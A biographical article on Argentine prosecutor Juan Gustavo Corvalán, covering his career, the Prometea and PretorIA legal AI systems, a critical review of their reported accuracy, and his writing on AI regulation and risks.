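# Juan Gustavo Corvalán: Buenos Aires prosecutor, law professor and founder of the IALAB artificial intelligence laboratory

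## Education, judgeship and the post of deputy prosecutor general

Juan Gustavo Corvalán is an Argentine lawyer who specialises in administrative law, the rules on what public authorities may do and how people can challenge them. He has served the City of Buenos Aires as a judge and as a deputy prosecutor general. He teaches at the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) and leads IALAB, its law faculty's artificial intelligence laboratory. He became known for Prometea, a system that his office developed from 2017 to draft legal opinions, the main written product of the post he held at the time.

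### The city's prosecutors and its courts

Corvalán's post belongs to the Ministerio Público Fiscal (MPF) of the City of Buenos Aires, the city's public prosecution service. A separate national prosecution service with almost the same name also works in the capital. Before the constitutional reform of 1994, national judges heard the city's ordinary cases. Article 129 of the reformed constitution gave the city its own government and courts, but the handover from the national courts remains incomplete. According to *Tribunal Superior de Justicia* (2025), a chapter of the city government's 2026 budget, national courts keep authority over civil, commercial, labour and much criminal litigation, while the city's courts hear administrative, tax and consumer cases, some crimes and minor offences. Law 24,588, a national statute, limits how much more the city can take over.

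The division of jurisdiction between the national and city courts has changed several times. A timeline by Jusbaires (2016), the city judiciary's publishing house, begins with the city constitution of 1996. The code for administrative and tax litigation followed in 1999, and agreements in 2001 and 2004 transferred groups of crimes from the nation to the city. *Traspaso de funciones* (Cappiello, 2026) reports that the national and city justice ministers signed another agreement in July 2026, which gives city judges more crimes to try. Corvalán's field has a simpler history, because the city's courts have had jurisdiction over disputes with the city government since their early years.

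In Law 1903, the *Ley Orgánica del Ministerio Público* (2005), the Legislatura de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires placed the city's prosecutors inside the judicial branch, with their own budget, and freed them from instructions by anyone outside their own structure. The law also covers two sister bodies, one for public defence and one for the protection of children and of people who need support to exercise their legal capacity. For the national prosecutors, the Congreso de la Nación Argentina passed a separate statute, Law 27,148, the *Ley Orgánica del Ministerio Público Fiscal* (2015). It defined their mission in nearly the same words as the city's law, as promoting the action of justice in defence of legality and of society's general interests. The two services act before different courts and have separate chains of command, so a city prosecutor takes no orders from the national one.

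That broad mission explains why prosecutors also work on cases in which nobody is accused of a crime. For example, a family may sue the city for refusing it a housing subsidy, or a company may sue because it thinks the city overcharged it in tax. The city's lawyers defend the city, and the prosecutor represents neither side. Law 1903 gives prosecutors a role in any matter that affects the public interest, including questions about whether a rule is constitutional, whether the case is before the right court, and whether the parties have had due process. The prosecutor studies the file and writes a legal opinion (*dictamen*) advising the court on how to decide. The judges make the decision and may depart from the advice.

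Such a case can pass through three levels, with a prosecutor assigned to each. It starts before a first-instance judge and may go on to an appeals chamber and then to the city's highest court, the Superior Court (Tribunal Superior de Justicia), whose five judges have the final word on city law. The Prosecutor General, who heads the MPF, acts in cases there but may hand them to deputies. Corvalán's title, Fiscal General Adjunto en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario, means that he is the deputy for administrative and tax matters, so his opinions go to the Superior Court.

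### From Cutral Co to a doctorate

Corvalán described his early life and education in a speech in the Patagonian province of Neuquén, at a summit on artificial intelligence, energy and water organised by the provincial government and IALAB. According to Cutral Co al Instante, a news site in his home town, he said he was born in Cutral Co and attended state primary and secondary schools in the province. He said he then took a law degree at UBA, went on to a doctorate in law and later studied artificial intelligence. He was introducing himself to a home audience and gave no dates. The account is plausible, but it is the only source for his schooling and first degree.

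The doctorate has better support. *Inteligencia artificial* (Corvalán, 2018), an article in a Brazilian journal of constitutional research, carries a biographical note that describes him as a doctor of legal sciences from the Universidad del Salvador, a private university in Buenos Aires. Authors usually supply such notes themselves, so this too is self-description, but unlike his speech, it appeared in an academic journal and names the university, which makes it easy to check. The note gives no thesis title or year, but it places the degree before 2018, which fits the order of events in his speech, where the doctorate came before his formal study of AI.

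According to the same note, he was a visiting professor on the master's programme in digital law at the University of Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. He was also doing postdoctoral research there, which was still under way in early 2018, since the note calls him a *postdoctorando*, the Spanish word for someone engaged in such research. His training up to that point was in public law. The note lists him first as a professor of administrative law at UBA, and the digital law programme is the only sign in it of a technical interest.

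### Judge and deputy prosecutor general

The 2018 note describes Corvalán as a judge in administrative and tax matters of the City of Buenos Aires who "currently" serves as deputy prosecutor general before the Superior Court, which suggests that he was a judge first. Both posts were in the same field of law. As a judge he would have decided disputes between residents and the city government, and as deputy prosecutor general he advised the Superior Court's judges.

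The wording could describe either a judge who kept his seat and took leave for another post or a former judge who still lists the office among his titles. If Corvalán gave up his judgeship to become deputy prosecutor general, he moved to a much less secure position. City judges hold their posts on good behaviour and lose them only through a formal trial. Under the law of the Legislatura de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, the Prosecutor General has discretion to appoint and remove deputies and to decide how many there are.

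Deputies also skip the appointment steps that other prosecutors go through. An ordinary prosecutor needs a proposal from the Council of the Magistracy, which runs the competitions for judicial posts, and an absolute majority in the city's Legislature. The Prosecutor General needs a nomination from the head of the city government and the approval of two thirds of all legislators. The amended law requires none of these steps for deputies, and the original law already left them out of the Council's procedure (Legislatura de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, 2005). A deputy's appointment therefore reflects the Prosecutor General's confidence more than success in a competition, although Corvalán's earlier judgeship was the kind of office normally filled by competition.

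A deputy prosecutor general has the same rank as an appeals chamber judge and earns that judge's salary plus half the difference between it and a Superior Court judge's salary. The deputy takes over cases in which the Prosecutor General must give the Superior Court an opinion, whenever the Prosecutor General so decides, and can stand in for him if he is absent or the office falls vacant. The deputy also supervises the prosecutors who work in the lower courts of the same field. Corvalán therefore both signed opinions and oversaw how others produced them, a useful position for changing how the office wrote its documents.

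The law bars anyone from prosecuting or harassing a deputy prosecutor general over the views in an opinion. The Prosecutor General may set general criteria for the whole service but must publish them, and they may not concern particular cases. A prosecutor who acts on a superior's instruction may record a different personal view.

Administrative and tax law is a small part of what the MPF presents to the public. Its report for 2024 has more than 130 pages, most of them on drug dealing, gender violence, cybercrime and the running of the service. According to the table of contents, about two pages cover innovation in administrative cases and another two cover the service's work before the Superior Court. Page counts are a poor measure of caseload, but they show that Corvalán's post was somewhat removed from the criminal prosecutions that the service publicizes most.

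His exact starting date is uncertain. The journal received his article in September 2017 and published it in the first issue of 2018, so he was a deputy by then at the latest. Juan Bautista Mahiques, the Prosecutor General under whom he served for most of the years since, took office only in October 2019, according to Sigal's (2026) Reuters report, *Milei appoints chief Buenos Aires prosecutor as new justice minister*. Corvalán must therefore have first become a deputy under an earlier Prosecutor General, and Mahiques either kept him on or reappointed him.

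Official evidence that Corvalán was deputy for administrative and tax matters begins with the *Memoria Institucional 2020* (2021) of the Ministerio Público Fiscal de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires. It also lists Pablo Garcilazo as deputy for management, Martín López Zavaleta for criminal matters and Marcelo Varona Quintian for minor offences. The *Memoria Institucional 2021* (2022), the *Memoria Institucional 2023* (2024) and the *Memoria Institucional 2024* (2025) list the same four people in the same posts. The team was unusually stable, given that one person can appoint or remove the deputies at will. The lists give only names and titles, so they add nothing about Corvalán's degrees or his time as a judge.

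In 2025, following a decision of the national Supreme Court, the Superior Court began to hear civil, commercial, labour and ordinary criminal cases that had been outside its jurisdiction. According to a resolution of the Ministerio Público Tutelar, the sister body that protects children, the court added two secretariats to its existing four, and the MPF appointed two more deputies, one for civil and commercial matters and one for labour. Until then, the court's non-criminal cases had mainly been administrative and tax cases, and Corvalán was the deputy responsible for them. The appointments made him one of several deputies who handle non-criminal cases.

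### After Mahiques

In March 2026 President Javier Milei made Mahiques national justice minister. Mahiques took indefinite leave from the MPF instead of resigning, Noticias del 6 reported in *Juan Bautista Mahiques jura como ministro de Justicia*. The site, relying on the newspaper Ámbito, wrote that the head of the city government, Jorge Macri, chose López Zavaleta to stand in. By law, the Prosecutor General chooses the substitute from among his deputies. López Zavaleta and Corvalán were both eligible, whoever made the choice.

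A permanent successor would have been due soon anyway, because the Prosecutor General serves for seven years and Mahiques had started in October 2019. On 3 September 2026 the Legislature elected López Zavaleta with 51 votes, the highest number so far for the office, according to Ámbito's *Martín López Zavaleta será el nuevo Fiscal General del Ministerio Público Fiscal*. The law requires 40 votes, two thirds of the 60 members. Chmois (2026), in *Legislatura porteña*, attributed the wide margin to a deal between Macri's party Pro, the Peronists and Milei's libertarians that also settled several other city posts. López Zavaleta took the oath before the Superior Court on 22 September, in the assembly hall of the UBA law faculty. La Prensa's account of the ceremony, *Martín López Zavaleta es el nuevo Fiscal General de la Ciudad* (2026), is labelled as sponsored content, but its central facts agree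 with Ámbito's report of the vote.

The new Prosecutor General has the same power over his deputies that Mahiques had, so Corvalán's post now depends on a man who held the same rank as he did for at least five years. The latest official confirmation that Corvalán holds the post is the MPF's report for 2024, revised in September 2025. The report's list leaves out the two deputies whom the MPF appointed during 2025, so it probably shows the leadership as it stood in 2024.

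There is some reason to think Corvalán stayed on. He had already remained through one change of Prosecutor General, in 2019, and not all of the team left with Mahiques. Garcilazo signed the Ministerio Público Fiscal's *Resolución FGAG 268/2026* (2026) as deputy on 30 July 2026, almost five months after Mahiques had left. However, that signature isn't evidence of Corvalán's own position, and it predates López Zavaleta's oath. It is safest to say that Corvalán was deputy prosecutor general from 2018 at the latest until at least 2024, and that his position under López Zavaleta is unconfirmed.

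## How he came to artificial intelligence: the Prometea system

Corvalán came to AI through his writing on digital government. In 2017 he published two articles on the digitisation of public administration, the second of which also covered AI, and co-wrote another on digital medical records. He argued in his 2018 article that an authority saves residents days when it stops moving paper from office to office. Digital files also allow software to search records and fill in documents, and he saw AI as a way to do this on a large scale.

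His own office was a suitable place to try. It issued 912 opinions in 2016, excluding criminal matters, and many were repetitive. According to *PROMETEA*, an account on the public servants' website Apolitical, drafting opinions in cases with an obvious result took so much effort that staff had little time for difficult ones.

Corvalán credited two people with helping him start. Luis Cevasco, the deputy then in charge of the Prosecutor General's office, backed the work on new technology inside the MPF and later co-wrote a study of AI and employment with Corvalán. Daniel Pastor, who led an institute for neuroscience and law, helped get the project going. Pastor's team had already built a program that calculated the time limits for prosecuting crimes, which resembles the first version of Prometea in that both checked deadlines.

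His formal training in AI is harder to trace. According to Cutral Co al Instante, he said in his Neuquén speech that he had taken a master's degree in the subject and had studied at Oxford and MIT. He didn't name the university that awarded the master's, and "studied at" could mean anything from a short course to a degree. The 2018 biographical note and the byline of a 2020 paper both list his law doctorate but no qualification in AI, so he may have earned the master's later or left it out. He also said in the speech that he first worked on predictive systems in 2016 and 2017.

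### Who built Prometea

Corvalán is usually called Prometea's co-creator, and the evidence supports that description. *PROMETEA* (Corvalán, 2020) credits the MPF and IALAB but names no programmers. La Nación described the team as AI programmers and lawyers from the laboratory. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Argentina*, an entry in an Oxford University atlas of AI in criminal justice, names a private company, ZTZ Tech Group, as the tool's maker, and Apolitical also says the company built it.

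Ignacio Raffa, an engineer or developer, may deserve particular credit for Prometea. Best Practice AI, a catalogue of AI projects, reproduces a press report that calls it "Ignacio Raffa's app". In the report, Raffa speaks a case number into his phone and within seconds receives a draft on a public housing case, with the office's letterhead. Corvalán led the project and supplied its legal purpose, but other people seem to have written much of the software.

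### From case number to draft opinion

The version Corvalán described in late 2017 mainly assembled documents. A staff member read the file, decided what kind of opinion it needed and opened Prometea by voice or in a chat window. The program prompted the user for the case number, copied the case title from the Superior Court's website and loaded a template, such as one for housing claims. After further prompts, it inserted the relevant laws and decrees, and warned the user if a deadline had passed or a formal requirement was missing. Staff corrected the draft before anyone signed it. The system was still experimental, and Corvalán hoped to use it for more than half of his office's files by the end of that year.

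The team then added a predictive function, which took over part of the first step. The user enters a case number, and the program looks for the lower courts' rulings in that case among more than 300,000 documents on digital portals. It compares those rulings with a database of earlier cases. If it finds a match, it proposes the solution from the earlier case and drafts an opinion applying it. A person still checks the result.

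To prepare this function, the team used more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the MPF's earlier opinions, which it grouped by topic and subtopic. Apolitical and the Blavatnik School of Government give a much larger figure of about 300,000 training documents, including some 2,000 rulings. Corvalán gives roughly 300,000 as the size of the collection that the program searches; its predictions were based on about 3,800 examples.

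Prometea combines rule-based automation, in which programmers write instructions such as "if the deadline has passed, show a warning", with machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from past examples. Corvalán described the predictive function as supervised machine learning, which uses examples that people have labelled, together with clustering, which groups similar documents.

People still did much of the work in the machine-learning part. Prometea suggested keywords that seemed to identify a certain type of case, and legal experts accepted, improved or discarded them. This made it easier to trace how the program had reached a result, which mattered to Corvalán because he opposed "black box" systems in the courts. It also meant that experts had to repeat the work for each new subject.

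### The success rate and the time savings

In the 2020 paper, Corvalán reported that Prometea predicted the solution to a case in less than 20 seconds with a 96% success rate, and that it let the office prepare 1,000 opinions in housing cases in 45 days instead of 174. He reported similar gains for other public bodies, such as 1,440 tax enforcement judgments in a month instead of 255. All these figures come from Corvalán himself, a developer of the system.

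He did not explain how he had measured the 96%. The paper does not give the number of cases behind the figure, indicate whether they were new to the program, or define success. Success could mean that Prometea's draft matched the view of the prosecutor who checked it or the Superior Court's eventual ruling. These standards differ because a prosecutor may be inclined to accept a finished draft, while the judges can reject the opinion.

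The Blavatnik School of Government and *Prometea*, an article in the University of Miami's Inter-American Law Review, nevertheless repeat the figure without qualification. *Inteligencia artificial en el sistema judicial argentino*, a working paper by Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño (2026) for the Argentine think tank CIPPEC, gives 90% instead and attributes it to reported data. Best Practice AI mentions 33 suggested rulings, all approved, but that is a small number and approval is not an independent test.

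The time savings are more believable, since a computer can fill in a template faster than a person can type it, but they measure drafting speed, not the number of cases the office handled. The Blavatnik School of Government and Böhmer and colleagues both report that output rose from about 130 cases a month to 490. These look like Corvalán's housing figures converted to monthly rates. At 22 working days a month, 1,000 opinions in 174 days is about 126 a month, and 1,000 in 45 days is about 489.

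Actual use was much lower. Böhmer and colleagues report that Prometea handled 658 cases between 2017 and 2020, on housing, employment and the rights of people with disabilities. At 490 a month, those cases would have taken about six weeks. The office issued 912 opinions in 2016, or 76 a month, so it rarely had enough work to need the higher speed.

### The traffic-accident tests

Corvalán gave much more detail about a different use of Prometea, in civil claims over traffic accidents in the Province of Buenos Aires, which has its own courts. Such a claim requires a causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable event caused the accident, the link is broken and the claimant can lose the right to compensation. Prometea's task was to read a first-instance judgment and report whether the link was intact or broken. Because a judge had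 already ruled, this was closer to finding a conclusion in a text than to predicting one.

The team ran the program on 18 randomly chosen judgments. It finished in four minutes, and Corvalán counted 17 results as correct, or 94.4%. Two of the 17 were not traffic-accident cases, and the program correctly set them aside for human review without deciding causation. In all of the other 15, Prometea found that the causal link was intact.

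That was also the more common answer in Corvalán's own survey of 400 Argentine files, where the link was intact in 84.8% of cases. A program that printed "link intact" for every accident case without reading it would have got the same 15 right. The test could show that Prometea told cases apart only if it included a reasonable number of broken links and Prometea found them.

The single error weakens the result further, because it means Prometea never correctly identified a broken causal link in this test. Corvalán's table gives the wrong prediction, in the Badillo case, only as "causal link". If this means that Prometea predicted an intact link, it missed the only broken one in the sample. If "causal link" was written by mistake for a broken link, Prometea was wrong the only time it predicted a break.

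A larger test gives better evidence. An early version scored 81.4%. After the team refined the keywords, Prometea got 83 of 86 judgments right, or 96.5%. In the province the link was intact in only 70.9% of the surveyed cases, so a program that always gave the same answer would have scored far lower. Prometea did separate the two groups in this test. It is unclear whether it would do as well on unfamiliar judgments, because Corvalán did not say that the team had kept these 86 apart while it improved the program. The score of 81.4% matches 70 correct answers out of 86, so the team may well have tested, adjusted and retested on the same files.

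The team also tried Prometea on 258 judgments from the City of Buenos Aires, whose rulings it had not been trained on. The success rate fell to 73.3%. Corvalán called this very positive in the circumstances and expected more than 90% after local training. But the link was intact in 90.7% of the city's cases, so a program that always answered "intact" would have got about 45 more judgments right than Prometea. That program would be useless because it would never find a broken link. Corvalán did not report how many of the broken links Prometea found, which would be the useful figure.

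### The Colombian trial and PretorIA

Outside assessments of Prometea vary considerably in how closely they examine it. The Inter-American Development Bank's *PROMETEA* (2020), a study by Elsa Estévez, Sebastián Linares Lejarraga and Pablo Fillottrani, presents the system as an example of how AI can raise productivity in the justice sector. Its account of the predictive function closely matches Corvalán's wording, which suggests that both rest on the developers' description. Prometea has kept its reputation in academic writing, and *¿Puede una IA ser su señoría ilustrísima?* (2025), by Gajardo González, Quimbayo Ocampo and Domínguez Huencho, cites it as a demonstration of AI's potential to make courts more efficient.

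Researchers in Colombia looked at Prometea more critically, because their Constitutional Court was considering the system. Anyone in Colombia can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right through an action called a *tutela*, and judges must send every *tutela* decision to the Court for possible review. Saavedra and Upegui (2021), in *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases*, a study from the legal research centre Dejusticia, count more than 620,000 files in 2019. The Court issued 404 rulings on *tutela* cases that year, so its staff had to find a very small number of important cases among those files.

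Corvalán learned of the problem at a conference in Bogotá in September 2018 and asked to see it for himself. He visited the Court with an IALAB engineer, and in November the Court, IALAB and the Universidad del Rosario agreed to run a trial. The trial covered health cases and ended in January 2019. IALAB announced that Prometea had analysed 2,016 decisions and picked out the 32 most urgent. In his 2020 paper, Corvalán wrote that the time needed to select urgent cases had fallen from 96 days to two minutes.

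The Court described the trial differently. The results it listed were lessons and obstacles: poor data, the difficulty of reading natural language, unsettled rights over the code, variables that could introduce bias, and the need to coordinate with other technology projects. It did not list a time saving. The two accounts are compatible if the program did sort the 2,016 decisions in minutes, but Corvalán's paper blurs the difference between sorting decisions quickly in a trial and making the Court faster.

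The publicity alarmed academics and civil society groups, who thought the Court had already adopted the system. Universidad de los Andes' *Herramientas digitales al servicio de la justicia en Colombia* (2021) records a debate the university held in March 2019. Participants objected that the public did not know the selection criteria and could not tell whether the Court could change them as conditions in the country changed. They feared bias and doubted that software could capture ideas such as fairness. The university recommended evaluating the system in stages and checking whether it selected the same cases people would have chosen without it.

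The project's promoters replied that Prometea would only support the judges, who could still look at the cases it had passed over. They said it would begin with simple cases, and that citizens would be able to consult the code if the project went ahead. These replies address who makes the decision, but only partly address the worry about selection, because with thousands of files arriving every day, staff are unlikely to reread many that the software has ranked as unimportant, even if the rules allow it.

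The Court decided to look at alternatives before committing. A private-sector alliance that was funding the work invited proposals from five groups, including teams from MIT and New York University, and again chose IALAB. From October 2019, IALAB worked with the Court's staff on what became a new system, PretorIA, which they presented publicly in July 2020.

PretorIA is much more modest than Prometea. It labels *tutela* decisions with categories the Court's staff defined, and uses the labels for searches, summary sheets and statistics. It does not propose how a case should end. When Saavedra and Upegui studied it in late 2020, it used classification rules that people had written from keywords and combinations of phrases, not machine learning, because the Court's staff knew the field well enough to write them. This took a lot of time, but it also answered part of the criticism, since the Court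 set the categories itself.

Saavedra and Upegui mainly object to the publicity. They write that the project's public image repeatedly bore "no resemblance to reality". Announcements in both countries described a working tool while the Court was still deciding what it wanted. The criticism applies to the Universidad del Rosario and the press as well as to IALAB, but Corvalán's "two minutes" claim fits the same pattern.

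Cutral Co al Instante also calls him a co-creator of PretorIA, fairly, since his laboratory developed it. The site adds that PretorIA won a prize as the best justice tool of 2020, but does not name who awarded it. At the end of that year the Court had not yet put the system into service. The need for it remains. Sarasua (2026), in *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas*, cites a press report that 5,000 *tutelas* arrive every day.

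### Replacement by ChatGPT

Corvalán's office began to move away from Prometea in 2024. According to Böhmer and colleagues, extending the system to new kinds of cases required intensive retraining and adjustment, and its developers started to replace it with generative AI. Since May of that year, staff have used ChatGPT in some public employment cases about pay. According to Mendizabal's *Courts in Buenos Aires are using ChatGPT to draft rulings*, staff upload the case documents, and ChatGPT suggests a template from a catalogue and writes a draft.

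According to the office's own studies, this cut drafting time from an hour to about ten minutes. At the time of Mendizabal's article, the office had used it in only 20 cases. Legal experts raised concerns about bias, personal data and invented content. Invented content was hardly a concern with Prometea, which filled in templates and reused earlier solutions. The newer tool is more flexible, but staff have to check its text more carefully.

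Cohen (2024) reported in *ChatGPT enters Buenos Aires courts in legal tech push* that Prometea was still in use that November for sensitive cases of gender and domestic violence. Those cases would normally fall to the criminal side of the MPF, where, according to Saavedra and Upegui, prosecutors used Prometea without its predictive function. If so, the system's document automation survived, but not the prediction that had made it famous.

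There is less evidence from after 2024. The Blavatnik School of Government's entry on Argentine rules as of August 2025 describes Prometea as still in use and quotes an Argentine lawyer, Agustín Mogni, as saying that prosecutors use it mainly for traffic violations and basic opinions. But the entry also presents the old count of 33 suggested rulings and 84 pending cases as current, so parts of it are out of date. Prometea is probably still used for some routine documents, but Corvalán's own office has turned to ChatGPT for at least part of the work he built Prometea to do.

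## What he has argued about the benefits and dangers of AI

Corvalán set out his general view of AI in the 2018 article that introduced Prometea. He called AI "the revolution of revolutions" because it can cope with the volume of data people now produce, and people cannot. He wrote that AI has a "luminous side", giving people better access to their rights and to public services, but also a "dark side" that threatens those same rights.

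### Access to services and a right to AI

Corvalán's case for the benefits of AI starts from inequality. He wrote that the City of Buenos Aires had a fully digital administration while some Argentine provinces had not begun the process, and that more than half of the world's population had no internet connection. He rejected the common view that a state should solve its most basic problems first and leave new technology for later. People who are online already suffer fraud, harassment and invasions of privacy wherever they live, he argued, so a state that waits lets new violations add to the old ones.

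Corvalán argued that AI would help by changing how people deal with the state. Instead of having to find the right page on a website or know what to look for with a search engine, users would say or type what they need, and the software would connect to the relevant systems and handle the request. Tom Gruber, one of the creators of Apple's assistant Siri, called this "intelligence at the interface". Corvalán expected it to matter most to people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups, and he gave Prometea as an early example. He thought a similar assistant could give patients access to their own medical records, if strong data protection was in place first.

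He also wrote that technology which serves rights in this way becomes a right itself. He based this on Law 27,078, known as Argentina Digital, which declares information and communication technology to be of public interest and refers to a human right to communications. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a right to a connection does not establish a right to an AI system, and he did not explain who would have to provide what, or to whom. IALAB's *Programa Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, an undated course outline, nevertheless lists a right of access to AI among the new legal categories of the digital world.

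### Existential risk

Corvalán began his discussion of AI's dangers with existential risk, which he linked to the possibility of humans losing control of AI systems. He quoted from the Asilomar principles, a 2017 statement that the Future of Life Institute published and Stephen Hawking signed. The passage calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of catastrophic and existential risks, and for strict safety and control measures. He then set the question aside as extremely complex and a matter for the medium and long term.

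The article cites James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* four times, always to describe how AI works, although the book is a warning about this danger. His legal proposals do partly reflect the concern, since he would forbid some uses of AI if nobody can guarantee a way to switch the system off or contain it.

### The nearer harms

The rest of his argument concerns harms that he thought were already happening. He first argued that to regulate AI, lawmakers have to understand how it works, as they do with food or medicines, and keep up as its methods change. They also have to treat its uses differently, because a wrong song recommendation does little harm, while a program that predicts an illness or advises on parole affects a person's fundamental rights.

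For the serious uses, Corvalán objected to black boxes, systems whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. He thought the most sophisticated systems of the time, including IBM's Watson and Siri, were all black boxes. He added that predictions affecting fundamental rights must not discriminate, and that developers cannot plead trade secrecy when a person's dignity is at stake. His argument about secrecy relied on an article of the American Convention on Human Rights that deals with freedom of expression and liability for abusing it. That is a weak basis for requiring a company to disclose its software, although he may well be right on other grounds.

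His main example was COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It weighs factors such as education and age at first offence, compares the person with a wider population and gives a score from 1 to 10. Corvalán had already written about such "oracles" in an August 2017 article for the news outlet Infobae. He drew on an investigation by ProPublica, which took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years.

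Only 20% of those whom COMPAS had marked as future violent offenders went on to commit a violent crime. For offences of all kinds, including minor ones such as driving with an expired licence, the figure was 61%. COMPAS more often wrongly marked Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as low risk. After ProPublica adjusted for criminal history, reoffending, age and sex, Black defendants were still 77% more likely to receive a higher risk score for violent crime. Corvalán mentioned in a footnote that Northpointe, the developer, had replied that the investigation contained technical errors.

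Corvalán wrote that some American programs have source code that takes race and gender into account. ProPublica's figures show unequal results, but they do not show that the code does this. Because Northpointe kept its calculation secret, outsiders could not tell what had caused the unequal results. A program that never receives a defendant's race can still produce unequal scores from facts that correlate with it, so deleting race from the code might change little. Corvalán also cited Eric Loomis, who argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that the program used gender improperly. He did not report the court's ruling.

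His argument that courts must explain their decisions would apply even to an unbiased score. If a judge ruled that one person did not owe another 20,000 pesos, said that he had considered various factors, and refused to explain how he weighed them, an Argentine court would call the judgment arbitrary. Corvalán concluded that Argentina's constitution and human rights treaties forbid courts to use a system like COMPAS even to help a judge decide on parole. He acknowledged that not every legal system always requires reasons, since juries in English-speaking countries give none for their verdicts.

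### His legal principles

In the article's sixth section he turned these concerns into principles for future regulation. He wanted lawmakers to act early, because the law had reacted too slowly to the internet and many people's rights had suffered in the meantime.

His first principle borrows from environmental law, in which precaution applies to potential risks and prevention to verified ones. It would forbid AI that affects fundamental rights in any of four situations:

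- the source code is closed or the system is a black box;
- nobody can trace how the algorithm works;
- nobody can guarantee an off switch or a safe means of containment;
- the system relies on distinctions that violate equality.

The remaining principles mostly impose duties. States must protect people's freedom to make their own choices as algorithms mediate their access to information. An AI system must allow an understandable explanation of the criteria behind any "conclusion, suggestion or result", and people must generally be able to follow its operations step by step. Public bodies must give the fullest possible access to how their systems process information. The principles also prohibit discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and economic position.

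Corvalán also proposed that when a system affects life, safety, liberty or health, the people who design, train or develop it should take no part in validating it, and that public authorities should be involved. The Colombian trial of Prometea concerned urgent health cases, but its headline figures came from the system's developers.

### From traceable systems to ChatGPT

In his 2020 paper on Prometea, Corvalán repeated the rule on understandable explanations almost word for word and wrote that all of the system's algorithms were traceable, so he could say that it met his own demand for traceability. ChatGPT cannot meet that demand because it is an artificial neural network, and he had written in 2018 that there is often no technical way to trace such a network's results, even if the developer opens the source code.

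Corvalán directed IALAB's guidelines for courts, *Guía de directrices para el uso de ChatGPT e IA generativa*, which date from about mid-2023. In them, he, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues wrote that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, deepen the black box problem. Outsiders do not know what data the company used to train the model or how it adjusted the answers, and nobody can trace how the network reaches a particular result. This makes it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to give the reasons that the law requires for a decision. They concluded that courts may never delegate decisions to the model, but may use it as an assistant to write drafts that a competent person must check and complete.

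The rule he proposed in 2018 excluded certain systems from serious uses, while the 2023 rule on delegation allows them but restricts how people rely on them. In 2018 he demanded an explanation even for a "suggestion", and he rejected COMPAS although judges still made the final decision. Under the 2023 rule, a judge could consult an untraceable system on the same question. The guide's discussion of black boxes refers to his earlier work but does not mention that that work would have excluded such systems.

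The change has a reasonable defence. A risk score is only a number, so a judge can do little except accept or ignore it. With a draft ruling, a judge can check the arguments, citations and account of the facts against the file without knowing how the model produced them. Nobody can trace a human judge's thinking step by step either; the law requires judges to state their reasons. Corvalán also left this defence open in 2018, when he ended his article by asking how much human intervention an AI result needs to be legitimate.

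The defence works well for summaries and routine orders, which are quick to check. It works less well for other uses the guide lists, such as weighing evidence, applying legal principles to a specific case and suggesting how to resolve it. *Directrices de uso de la IA generativa de texto y ChatGPT*, a published summary by Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues (2024), includes a sample ChatGPT prompt for comparing three witnesses' testimony and pointing out contradictions. A judge would have to read all three statements closely to check the answer properly, which would take up much of the time saved, but a judge who didn't do so would be leaving part of the weighing of evidence to the model.

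The guide warns that listing a use does not mean it will produce correct results, and it calls for "controlled and strictly supervised experimentation". The 2024 summary keeps the ban on delegating decisions but omits black boxes from its list of the technology's limitations. It is also inconsistent about research, since it advises courts not to use generative AI as a search engine but lists searching for existing case law as a possible use.

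### Automation and jobs

In 2018 Corvalán named protection from algorithms that replace and surpass people as one of three great challenges for the law. He was more relaxed about employment in *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, an article that appears to date from 2019. He and his co-author Julián Palumbo, who headed the MPF's department for systematisation and analysis, argued that the mass unemployment the economist John Maynard Keynes had foreseen was "ever further away". Much of their evidence came from Corvalán's own office.

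Corvalán and Palumbo argued that automation replaces tasks, and that few jobs consist entirely of tasks a machine can do. They divided the office's work into 169 tasks and judged that software could fully automate 54 and partly automate 41. The other 74, or 44%, needed critical thinking or problem-solving under great uncertainty, which AI could not replace "for now". Six employees gave up routine work, such as finding an old opinion and saving it under a new name, and moved to legal research or more complex cases. Corvalán and Palumbo called this combination of human and artificial intelligence "augmented intelligence".

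The office shows that an employer can use the time saved to give staff better work, but not that most employers will. A public prosecution service has no profits to raise by cutting staff, and six people are a very small sample. Their other main evidence was Japan, a leader in robotics, where unemployment fell from 5.1% in 2010 to 2.4% in 2018. But Japan's ageing population has also left it short of workers, so its low unemployment is weak evidence about the effect of robots.

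The division of tasks is also out of date. By 2023 the court guide listed developing legal arguments and assessing evidence as possible uses of generative AI, and both involve the critical thinking that the earlier study had said could not be automated. Corvalán and Palumbo had expected to revise their classification as the technology improved, so this does not refute their method, but it makes their conclusions less reassuring because the share of work that AI cannot do may keep shrinking.

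### The Neuquén speech and his recent views

Corvalán's public tone became more enthusiastic after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 he published an article in the legal journal La Ley, asking in its title whether generative AI was a new Renaissance and referring to an explosion of collective human intelligence. The court guide, which dates from about the same time and cites the article, includes a long list of AI errors and biases, so he was still thinking about the risks.

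He was more emphatic in a speech in Neuquén, apparently in early 2025. According to Cutral Co al Instante, he told the audience that AI would change human beings as we know them, whether people liked it or feared it, and that rejecting or denying it "is the worst thing we can do as a society". He said he wanted AI to improve people as humans, and did not want it to take their jobs while "we go off to live on Mars". He also suggested that Neuquén, home to the Vaca Muerta oil and gas field, could become a centre for AI in the energy industry.

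The setting in Neuquén helps explain the tone. His laboratory co-organised the event, companies took part, and a local news report would naturally pick out the most quotable lines. Still, he presented the transformation of human beings as a reason to take part, in clear contrast to 2018, when he worried that automation might endanger human diversity, randomness and imperfection and proposed a fundamental right to protect them.

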